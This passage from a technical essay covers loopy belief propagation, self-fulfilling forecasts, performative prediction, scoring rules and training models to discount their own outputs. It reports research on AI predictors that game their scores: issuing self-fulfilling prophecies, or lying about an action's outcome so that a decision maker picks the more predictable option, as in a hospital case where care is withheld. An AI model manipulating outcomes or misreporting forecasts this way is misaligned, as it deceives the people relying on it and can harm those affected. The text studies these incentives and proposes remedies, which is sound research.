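Loopy propagation can also produce pairwise probabilities that no joint distribution could have, even though each step follows a sensible local rule. If all three couplings in the ring are −1 and there is no evidence, it gives each pair an 88% chance of disagreeing. At most two of the three pairs can disagree at once, so the three chances can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 264%. The exact chance is 66% per pair. Byrnes's worry about the update from consequences concerned systems of this general sort.

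### Damping and other repairs

Murphy and colleagues got very poor results from averaging the two values between which a network oscillates. They also tried damping, in which each message sent is a weighted average of the newly computed message and the previous one. Damping doesn't change the points where the algorithm can settle, because the old and new messages are equal at those points. It made oscillation much rarer on the difficult networks, but some of the probabilities the algorithm settled on were far from correct. Mooij and Kappen report as folklore among researchers that a failure to converge often means the Bethe approximation itself is poor, in which case forcing convergence won't help much.

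Heskes gives two reasons belief propagation can fail to converge. Sometimes the updates overshoot, and damping fixes this. In other cases the minimum is unstable under propagation, however small the steps are. In his four-variable example, taking a tenth of the usual step made the cycling smoother but didn't stop it. A slower method with two nested loops of computation is guaranteed to reach a minimum of the Bethe free energy, but Heskes leaves open whether the result is worth the effort.

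In *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024) change the messages themselves. Ordinary belief propagation subtracts what Y just sent to X from X's message to Y. This is not enough on a graph with loops, because some of Y's evidence also reaches X by longer routes. Circular Belief Propagation multiplies the subtracted message by an adjustable factor α, so it can subtract more or less than Y sent. Another factor, κ, scales down each variable's total evidence to counter the amplification in loops, and two more rescale the couplings and the outside evidence.

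These factors have to be learned. On small graphs, Bouttier and colleagues fitted them to exact probabilities. For large graphs, they fed in pure noise and adjusted α until the messages in opposite directions along a link were no longer correlated, because any correlation under uninformative input must come from the loops. On random graphs of nine variables, ordinary propagation did well when a fifth of the possible links were present, but failed badly on some graphs once three tenths were present. The fitted version stayed accurate even with every link present, though a more complex method, loop-corrected belief propagation, did better on the sparser graphs. The noise-trained version also beat ordinary propagation at restoring images of handwritten digits with half their pixels missing.

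Bouttier and colleagues prove that some choice of α and κ makes the algorithm converge for any evidence. But their proof makes both factors small, and as κ approaches zero every probability approaches 0.5. Accuracy depends on the fitting, which has to be repeated when the couplings change.

### Training a model with loopy inference inside it

A developer could also keep the algorithm and train the model's parameters until loopy propagation gives the right answers. In the ring, lowering h from 0.5 to about 0.20 makes loopy propagation settle on the correct value, 0.731. But h then no longer measures the evidence. An exact calculation with h = 0.20 would give 0.60, so replacing the approximate algorithm with an exact one would make the trained model worse. The adjustment also doesn't carry over perfectly to other cases. If the true evidence is 1.0 and the model scales it down in the same proportion,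 loopy propagation gives 0.86 instead of the exact 0.88.

Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011) prove in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* that for certain distributions, no parameters make belief propagation converge to the correct probabilities. Their simplest example has four variables, all linked with equal strength and each equal to +1 half the time. If each pair agrees more than 75% of the time, belief propagation can't reproduce both the single-variable and pairwise probabilities. The Bethe free energy has no minimum at those probabilities, and changing the parameters tilts its surface without changing the curvature, so no parameters can create one. Training then pushes the results back and forth between regions on either side of the target, and they can end up further from it than they were before training. Pitkow and colleagues addressed this by averaging the results of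 many runs with slightly different parameters.

### Loop error and causal error in the two-box task

Location, choice and contents form a triangular loop in the causal graph of the two-box problem, but the graph has no causal cycle. Bolt and van der Gaag study the same triangle with an added report on the outcome.

Suppose the prize is in box 1 60% of the time and the expert always finds it. The last column is for a model that picks box 1 as often as the expert does, but without access to the prize's location.

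| Known | Question | Expert chose, exact | Expert chose, loopy | Model chose, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Will there be a prize? | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A prize was found | Was it in box 1? | 0.60 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Box 1 was chosen | Will there be a prize? | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

When nothing is known, propagation treats location and choice as independent, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Bolt and van der Gaag call this a convergence error, which occurs when two dependent messages meet at a common effect. The figure is still correct for a model that chooses blindly, because its choice is independent of location.

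The row in which someone learns only that the expert found a prize shows double counting. The expert always finds one, so this observation carries no information and the probability of box 1 should stay at 0.60. But observing the contents lets messages circulate, and each lap multiplies in the same 60-to-40 prior again, until the computed probability of box 1 reaches 1. Messages can't circulate this way until the contents or their effects are observed.

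Fixing the choice as an observed variable breaks the loop, because the message from an observed variable doesn't depend on the messages it receives from its other neighbours. Propagation then becomes exact and gives a prize a probability of 1. This is correct for an onlooker watching the expert, but for a model that picked box 1 itself, the correct probability is 0.60.

The difference comes from a single message. The choice node sends the location node P(choice | location), which here is 1 for box 1 and 0 for box 2. An intervention drops this same factor. If the arrow from location to choice is removed, the message disappears and propagation gives 0.60. Removing the arrow also removes the loop in this small graph, but a larger graph could have other loops that would need to be handled separately. Replacing loopy propagation with an exact algorithm corrects the loopy column of the table, but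 the model still assigns probability 1 to finding a prize in whichever box it picks.

### Networks that pass no explicit messages

The theorems above apply to algorithms with known variables and links. Graph neural networks are the learned systems most like these algorithms, since they pass learned messages between the nodes of a graph. Bouttier and colleagues think that removing only part of the returning message could improve these networks, but they offer this as a direction for research, not a result.

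An ordinary language model has no variable labelled "location" and no coupling J to put into Mooij and Kappen's condition, so the ring can't be used to predict the size of any error in such a model. Reading its own text doesn't make a model a case of loopy propagation either, since self-delusion also occurs with exact inference.

Any reasoner that loses track of where a conclusion came from can double count evidence. A model might write down a tentative conclusion, derive a claim from it, and later cite that claim as independent support for the conclusion. An inspector could test for double counting by giving a model one witness's report and then a second report that openly repeats the first. If the model's confidence rises as much as it would for two independent witnesses, it is counting the same evidence twice. Self-delusion can't explain this result, because other people wrote both reports.

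## Deciding whether a forecast that affects its subject has a consistent answer

Unlike the loop in the two-box graph, a published forecast can create a causal cycle, as when the skippers read that many boats will get into trouble and stay in port. A forecaster who anticipates this has to choose a number based on how the skippers will react to that same number.

Let p be the published probability of trouble and f(p) the actual probability once people have reacted to the forecast. A fixed point is a forecast where p = f(p). An inspector can ask whether a fixed point exists, then whether there is only one, and finally whether a forecaster who keeps revising will reach it.

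### Four ways of responding to a forecast

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and random noise. If q is the actual chance of trouble, a forecaster who anticipates the reaction gives us

p = q

q = f(p)

and trouble then occurs with probability q. The model is cyclic because each equation refers to the other's variable. Tonight's accidents do not reach back in time to this morning's forecast. The equations describe a settled state and leave out the steps that led to it. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, say the same of markets, where price depends on supply and demand and they depend on price, although the process has no cycle when followed through time.

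Cyclic equations can have no solution or more than one. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, the pair x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ holds whenever the two variables are equal, while x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ has no solution. A forecast that affects its subject can likewise have no consistent answer or several, depending on the shape of f.

Suppose first that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If the forecast is 0, everyone sails and the chance of trouble is 90%. If it is 1, most boats stay in port and the chance is 10%. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p gives p = 0.5, the only forecast that is correct once published.

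The next two cases are S-shaped curves, on which people react strongly to changes in the forecast near 50% but hardly react to changes near 0% or 100%. On the falling curve, f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(8(p − 0.5))), a higher forecast makes trouble less likely. On the rising curve, f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(−8(p − 0.5))), a higher forecast makes trouble more likely, as when a forecast of a bank failure leads depositors to withdraw their money.

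In the last case, the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% therefore leads to a 90% chance of death, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast can be correct.

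The table shows what happens if a forecaster starts at 0.60 and each time publishes the probability that resulted from the previous forecast.

| Response | Fixed points | Successive forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.5 | 0.60, 0.42, 0.56, 0.45, 0.54 | settles on 0.5 |
| Falling S-curve | 0.5 | 0.60, 0.31, 0.82, 0.07, 0.97 | alternates between 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Rising S-curve | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 | 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 | settles on 0.98 |
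| Step | none | 0.60, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90, 0.20 | alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 |

Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies the remaining error by the slope of f at that point. The straight line has a slope of −0.8, so errors change sign and shrink by a fifth each time. The falling S-curve has a slope of −2 at 0.5, so errors double until the forecasts reach the flatter parts of the curve. The rising S-curve has a slope of 2 at its middle fixed point, and a forecaster who starts at 0.49 ends up at 0.02, while one who starts at 0.51 ends up at 0.98.

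Smaller revisions help in only one of these cases. If the forecaster moves halfway from the old forecast to the new result, each revision multiplies the error on the falling S-curve by (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and the forecasts settle on 0.5. On the rising curve the factor is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so forecasts near the middle fixed point still move away from it. On the step, smaller revisions bring the forecast close to 70%, where it is still wrong by at least 20 percentage points.

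### When a consistent forecast must exist

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, used a fixed-point argument to answer social scientists' worry that people's reactions might make correct public forecasts impossible. Some voters may join the predicted winner and others may rally to the loser, so a candidate's vote share, f(p), depends on the published forecast, p. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the curve f starts on or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that value will match the vote.

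The same reasoning covers forecasts with many possible outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees a fixed point if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the outcome probabilities.

A common objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so f can't be continuous. This matters little in a large electorate where voters change their minds one at a time, because the forecaster can publish a share that is wrong by at most about one vote. It matters much more when everyone reacts at the same threshold, as in the intensive care unit. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct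 public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

The existence proof also doesn't show whether the consistent forecast is a good one to publish. Suppose the hospital replaces its threshold with a gradual rule, under which the chance of extra care rises linearly from 0% at a forecast of 65% to 100% at a forecast of 75%. Then f is continuous and has a fixed point at about 68%. At that forecast, about 31% of the patients get the extra care, and about 68% of all the patients die. The forecast is accurate, but only 20% would have died if the hospital had given everyone the extra care. Repeated revision wouldn't find this fixed point either, because the slope of f there is −7.

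With the original threshold, a forecaster could still be right on average by randomising. If it announces exactly 70% for five patients in seven and slightly more for the other two, 90% of the first group and 20% of the second will die. The overall death rate is then 5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 70%. Anyone who checks all the forecasts of about 70% together will find them accurate, although each group's forecast was badly wrong.

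The function f has exactly one fixed point if its output never changes by more than some fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in the forecast. This is Banach's theorem, which also guarantees that repeated revision converges to that point. For a single yes-or-no event, a continuous f that only falls also has exactly one fixed point, however steep it is, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once. There can be several fixed points only if raising the forecast sometimes makes the event more likely.

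Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The response is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so repeated revision moves away from 60% and towards one of the others. A newspaper that starts at 59% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the bank is nine times as likely to suffer a run in the second case. Accuracy alone can't tell the newspaper which of them to publish.

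### Causal graphs with cycles

The do-calculus test from earlier relies on d-separation, the rule for reading independence off a graph. With cycles, d-separation can give the wrong answer. Bongers and colleagues have an example that is easier to picture with two commentators, who each publish an estimate of a company's value and partly follow each other. The weights they give each other's estimates are x₁ and x₂, and their own views are e₃ and e₄, all chosen independently. The published estimates are

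x₃ = x₁x₄ + e₃

x₄ = x₂x₃ + e₄

Once a reader has seen both estimates, the two commentators' weights are no longer independent. The d-separation rule wrongly implies that they are, because every path between the weights runs through a chain whose middle variable the reader has observed. Solving the equations means dividing by 1 − x₁x₂, which puts a factor |1 − x₁x₂| into the joint probability. This factor can't be written as a product of one term for each weight, so learning about one weight changes what the reader should believe about the other.

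A stricter rule called σ-separation avoids this error. It groups all variables that influence one another, such as the two estimates. An observed variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks a path only if one of its arrows along that path points to a variable outside its group. The arrow between x₃ and x₄ stays inside the group, so the path remains open and the rule no longer implies independence. In a graph without cycles, every group contains one variable, so σ-separation is the same as d-separation. According to Bongers and colleagues, d-separation also remains valid in some cyclic models, including certain ones with only discrete variables or linear equations. Forecasts that people react to nonlinearly are usually outside these exceptions, because a probability is a continuous variable.

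Forré and Mooij (2019), in *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias*, prove the three rules of the do-calculus for a broad class of cyclic models, with σ-separation in place of d-separation. They extend back-door adjustment in the same way. They also extend a procedure for computing effects from a log, but they don't claim that it finds every effect the graph and data determine.

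These results require equations that are consistent with one another. Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for its own variables once the other variables are given. Simple models have a single well-defined distribution before and after every intervention, and Forré and Mooij's rules apply to them. In the forecasting model, p = q always has one solution for p, and q = f(p) always has one for q. The two equations together have exactly one solution if and only if f has exactly one fixed point, so only the linear response and the falling S-curve qualify as simple models. The definition does not require stability, so the falling S-curve qualifies even though a forecaster who revises in full steps never reaches the state that the equations describe.

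### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

Intervening on the forecast replaces the equation p = q with a constant, which removes the arrow from the chance of trouble to the forecast and breaks the cycle. If an editor sets the skippers' forecast at 30% whatever the forecaster thinks, the chance of trouble is f(0.3) = 0.66. In the intensive care unit, P(death | do(forecast = 60%)) is 0.9 and P(death | do(forecast = 80%)) is 0.2. Both are well defined, although no forecast for these patients is consistent. Given f, a predictor can therefore always calculate the chance of the outcome if a particular forecast were published.

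The cut works because the forecast is part of the only cycle. Bongers and colleagues give a model in which an intervention instead removes the solution. Two variables reinforce each other at full strength, and a third offsets the reinforcement exactly. Once the third variable is fixed, each of the other two would have to be greater than itself. Fixing one forecaster's forecast could have a similar effect if that forecaster's revisions were holding a market steady while other forecasters followed each other.

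Even in a simple model, conditioning on a forecast can give a very different answer from intervening on it. Suppose half of all nights are rough, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and half are calm, with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The forecaster can see the weather and publishes the fixed point, which is 60% on rough nights and 40% on calm ones.

| Forecast | Trouble when the forecaster chose it | Trouble if someone publishes it every night |
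|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | 55% |

High forecasts prevent trouble, as the right column shows. But in the log, trouble follows high forecasts more often than low ones, because the weather affects both the forecasts and the trouble. A predictor that learns from the log and then issues its own forecasts without seeing the weather will expect whatever it forecasts to come true, which is another case of self-delusion.

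The forecast was 60% on every rough night in the log, so an analyst can't learn the rest of the curve from it. To know f, the analyst has to get someone to publish other forecasts sometimes, preferably at random.

### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

In 2019 Demski published a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers any question about the future and learns to reduce its errors. Its designers slowly realise that it might do this by making self-fulfilling prophecies. Much of the debate that followed concerned whether the machine would need to understand that it was predicting its own effects.

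*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) argues that a predictor can make self-fulfilling prophecies without being self-aware. In one scenario, predictor A makes forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. A has good reason to believe that another predictor, B, is extremely accurate, and it expects an important person to ask B for advice and act on the answer. If B's forecast in the story turns out false, A changes the forecast to match the events. But the person would have acted differently on the new forecast, so A has to change the events too. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and the events agree. B could be a later copy of A, and A wouldn't need to know this.

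Maxwell came to doubt that the revisions must settle, because each kind makes the story more plausible in one respect but can undo the gain from the other. With the falling S-curve, for example, they never settle. He still thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, because consistent stories are among the most plausible.

He adds that a beam search could do the same thing by discarding every partial story in which B is wrong. Suppose A assigns equal probability to B answering "run" and "no run" when someone asks about a bank. A run happens 90% of the time after B answers "run" and 40% of the time after B answers "no run". The stories in which B correctly answers "run" have a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and those in which B correctly answers "no run" have a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If A keeps only those stories, its probability that B will say "run" rises from 50% to 60%,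 even though A has no new information about B's reasoning. This is the same update from consequences as in the solar-cell example, with B's reputation in place of the sensible articles.

A predictor that simulates itself could also approach a fixed point by accident. The simulated predictor contains a simulation of its own, and so on until one of them runs out of computing power and crashes. The level above the crash forecasts a world with no forecast. Each higher level forecasts a world that has received the forecast from the level below, which amounts to applying f once more. With the skippers' straight line and a 90% chance of trouble when nobody forecasts anything, the levels give 90%, 18%, 76% and so on, approaching 50%. On the falling S-curve, the published figure would end up near 2% or near 98%, depending on whether the number of levels was odd or even.

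Ordinary use may be enough to find a consistent answer. Operators who distrust an answer might keep asking the same question, while the predictor takes into account how people reacted to its last reply. Once the predictor repeats its answer, they have found a fixed point and stop asking. Maxwell notes that two predictors that know nothing about themselves could do this if each is told what the other has forecast. A capable predictor might also foresee the whole exchange and give the final answer at once.

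The timing of the training data determines whether training encourages any of this. Byrnes distinguishes prediction from what he calls postdiction, in which the answer is already settled when the system guesses it. A model that learns from last year's stock prices can't change them, so a forecast that would have moved the market doesn't reduce its error. If the model learns from a live ticker while traders watch its forecasts, a forecast that pushes the price towards itself has a smaller error. Training may then strengthen whatever habits produced that forecast.

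Gradient descent doesn't automatically exploit this opportunity. It normally treats the recorded price as a constant and moves the forecast towards it, without calculating how a different forecast would have changed the price. Hudson lists other ways a model could come to exploit its influence. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or the market might keep only the models that scored best, which rewards influence however each model was trained. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly to a world that reacts to its forecasts, or developers might use a training method that doesn't rely on gradients.

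### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper and is also the usual training objective for language models. The quadratic, or Brier, score is strictly proper too. Both results assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

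Without that assumption, a forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose a newspaper's forecast of a bank run changes the chance of a run to f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 60%. The expected Brier penalty, where lower is better, is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p²

A forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 100% has a penalty of 0.20, the lowest possible, even though it leads to a run only 80% of the time. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that a run is certain, which also makes a run more likely. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 82%, which leads to a run 71% of the time.

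Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw for some response curve, even among curves with a single fixed point and a slope below one. They also show that, if the response is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. The skippers' line is an exception because its fixed point is at 0.5, where the pull towards more predictable outcomes is equal in both directions.

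The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most half the maximum steepness of f. In the newspaper example, the limit is 25 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the list of forecast probabilities and the list of true ones averaged 0.10.

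For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows a limit on how steep f is can build a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as desired. But the rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a forecaster might earn millions for precision near two thirds and a few cents for the same precision near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

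Even when a scoring rule leads to fixed points, it can favour some over others. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The rule discourages the uncertain forecast but gives the other two the same expected penalty, although the bank will probably survive in one case and probably suffer a run in the other.

### What retraining converges to

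Performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues named in a 2020 paper, is the study of models whose deployment changes the data. Researchers distinguish two goals for these models. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error once its own influence is counted, like the newspaper that forecasts 100%. A performatively stable model best fits the data that its own deployment produces. For probability forecasts scored with a strictly proper rule, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

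Perdomo and colleagues proved when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. Each round deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits the next model to them. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the model or the data. For one probability with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the maximum steepness of f, so the condition reduces to a slope below one. The skippers' line meets it at 0.8. The falling S-curve doesn't, and full retraining alternates between two bad forecasts. The condition is a guarantee, so retraining may still converge where it fails. The rising S-curve violates it, yet retraining settles on one of the outer fixed points unless it starts exactly in the middle.

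Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated gradient steps in place of full retraining, and later work added versions that use random samples of data. Under squared error, a small step moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome, which is the same partial revision that worked for the falling S-curve. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies this kind of training, which treats the outcome as fixed while the forecast changes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove versions of the result in that title for several settings. For example, a prediction market ends close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price.

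Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in these methods because the starting point and other accidents determine which fixed point the predictor reaches, rather than the fixed point's effects. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but the resulting forecast can still do harm. If a newspaper happened to start at 61%, its forecast would still make a run on the bank likely.

### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

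Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 to remove the feedback. In their design, a counterfactual oracle writes an answer, and a random device occasionally hides it from everyone. The oracle earns a score only when the answer is hidden, based on how well it matches what happened. It therefore scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer. For the skippers, that forecast would be 90%, which is a useful warning but stops being true once they read it.

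The device hides answers at random because the oracle has to estimate P(trouble | do(answer unread)), and randomization makes this equal to the frequency of trouble on the nights when an answer was hidden. If operators left answers unread only when they were busy or the question seemed unimportant, the oracle would learn about quiet nights. But hiding answers at random makes learning slow and leaves some real warnings unread. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets one score per hundred questions, and the skippers sail without a forecast that night.

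Hiding one oracle's answer also doesn't stop people from reacting if another oracle publishes a similar forecast, and that reaction brings the cycle back. Maxwell therefore suggests asking what would happen if people ignored every such predictor, present and future. Nobody can score an oracle's answer to that question by comparing it directly with what happens, because nobody can switch off all the other predictors.

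To decide how to respond to a danger, people need more than a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. They can ask for one forecast per possible action, such as the chance of death with and without extra care. The forecast influences the outcome through the action, so once the action is specified, the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. Each question has to be about an intervention, meaning what would happen if someone took the action. A predictor asked about evenings "when the harbour is closed" may instead describe the stormy evenings on which harbour masters usually close it, and so make closing the harbour look dangerous.

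This method creates a new incentive to lie, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. In their example, which Hudson repeats, one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and a decision maker picks whichever the predictor rates higher. If the predictor is honest, its expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it claims that the better action leads to a good outcome only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. In the intensive care unit, the predictor can claim that extra care would raise mortality above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, nobody tests the false claim, and the predictor scores well for its accurate forecast of 90% without care. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single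 predictor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

Choosing actions at random some of the time gives a single predictor a reason to be honest, but every action must then have some chance of selection, including disastrous ones. Hudson instead proposes using at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome more predictable raises every predictor's score equally, so none of them benefits. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. If one predictor claims 20% for the better action while the other honestly says 50%, the decision maker still takes that action. The liar's expected score is −0.92 against the honest predictor's −0.69, a loss of 0.22. Overstating the forecast for the worse action doesn't help either, because the decision maker would then take that action and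 expose the error.

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this, so developers shouldn't expect it to arise by chance.

He tested the idea on small simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately let models benefit from influencing the choice. Models trained on their own scores became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained on the joint score didn't learn to manipulate the choice. When he applied joint scoring to models that already manipulated the choice, a version that used two slightly different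 forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster than removing the incentive alone.

The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real predictors do not. Hudson's two-forecast version gives some evidence that small disagreements do no harm, but he leaves larger differences in information and tests on real data to future work. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what the diner orders there, so the forecast for each restaurant again affects its own subject.

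## Training a model to discount its own outputs

A model that learns only from an expert's records never sees its own actions during training, so it cannot learn that they mean something different from the expert's. The main remedies for self-delusion let the model act and then give it information it could not have produced itself, either an expert's advice or the real result.

### Learning from an expert's advice

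Ortega and colleagues describe a training procedure that makes a model treat its past actions as interventions. It needs an expert who knows the hidden cause and can answer questions during training. In a version of the two-box problem with several turns, it works like this:

1. A random draw places the prize. The expert learns where it is, but the model doesn't.
2. The model gives a probability for each box the expert might open.
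3. The model draws a box from those probabilities and opens it.
4. The expert reveals which box it would have opened. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that box.
5. The model predicts what is in the box it opened itself, then sees the contents and receives the usual loss for that prediction.
6. The game continues from the model's choice. The expert's answer never enters the model's context.

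Ortega and colleagues call step 4 counterfactual teaching, because the loss depends on what the expert would have done, and step 5 factual teaching.

The model finds the prize in half of the games, whichever box it opens first, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the expert recommends box 2 on the next turn, and the model learns to switch. The model could not learn this from the expert's own records, because the expert never found a frog.

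The general argument starts from how often each history occurs in training. With θ for the hidden cause, a for the model's actions and o for observations, a history has the probability

P(θ) × Π P_model(aₜ | earlier actions and observations) × P(oₜ | θ, actions so far, earlier observations)

The model had no access to θ, so the middle factor cancels and leaves the interventional posterior. Logarithmic loss is lowest when the model's probability for each expert action equals that action's frequency after the same history, which is also what the Bayesian control rule gives. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best solution and that training finds it.

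Training must not send gradients back through the action sampled in step 3. That action affects what the model sees next, and therefore its later losses. If gradients passed through it, training would also adjust the model's choices to make later predictions easier, which would build in the update from consequences. The model would become more likely to open a box with predictable contents, even if the expert never opened it, and its probabilities would no longer match the expert's. Blocking the gradient treats the action as fixed, as do(a) requires.

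DAgger, an older imitation algorithm, also lets the learner act and asks an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, but it addresses a different problem. A model that learns to drive may drift towards the kerb, where the expert never went, so the expert's records don't show how to recover. DAgger fills this gap but does little for a model that already predicts the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues point out that if there is a hidden cause, even that model goes wrong when it acts.

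Discounting its own outputs is harder for a language model because either the model or the user may have written a given word. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating x, a token the model observes, and do(x), the same token written by the model, as two different symbols. A sequence of three binary tokens has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each token can be either an observation or an intervention. Training has to cover both observations and interventions, and the context has to show who wrote each token.

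### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose a developer has only recordings of the expert. In one, the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize. During training, the model picks box 2 instead. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2, so the game can't continue.

If the developer took the rest of the game from another recording, in which the expert opened box 2, the prize would always be there, because the expert only opened box 2 when it held the prize. The combined game would reward the model whichever box it picked, and teach it the same delusion. Collecting every possible sequence of actions and observations wouldn't help, because sequences that begin alike may come from different hidden causes.

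In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem that required assumptions about the hidden causes. One later paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), distinguishes hidden causes the expert could see from those it could not.

### Retraining on real results

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no expert after the initial training. The model acts, someone records what happened, and the model trains on the new records. If the hidden cause varies independently of the model's actions, conditioning on an action in the new data gives the same answer as intervening, and nobody has to observe the hidden cause. The developer also has to keep the old records separate from the new ones. If a developer mixes equal numbers of expert games and model games without labels, the two-box model will learn that a chosen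 box contains a prize 75% of the time, which is wrong for both players.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, and a player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, while the last five change from game to game. An expert that knows the whole code never needs more than 15 moves. A small transformer learned from the expert's games, which didn't include the code. It could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the other five.

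An expert flips one of the last five switches only if it is in the wrong position, so a model that copies the expert may flip some of them at random and then predict that the lock will open. To measure this delusion, the researchers compared the model's probability of success with the correct probability using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model is certain of success when the true chance is one in four, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.386.

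| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining reduced the delusion to about an eighth of what it had been. The model got better at predicting when it would fail, but it opened hardly any more locks. The bottom row shows that the expert games were still useful, because they taught the model the fixed digits and the rules, which it couldn't learn from random play in the same total number of training steps.

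### When a model expects its later moves to be poor

In the casino example, asking a predictor for winning play misled it about a hidden cause. Douglas and colleagues found that such a request causes a second error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, even when nothing about the game is hidden. The model judges each move by how well the players in its training data did afterwards, although it would play differently from them.

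In one illustrative game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Half start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all games are wins that began with a diamond. The other half start with a heart and win half the time, which gives 1/4 of all games. The model's probability of a diamond, given a win, is therefore

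(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

The random players started with a diamond half the time, so asking for success makes the best first card less likely. But every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more. If the model starts with a diamond, it will play the rest perfectly and win, but its probability for the first card doesn't take this into account.

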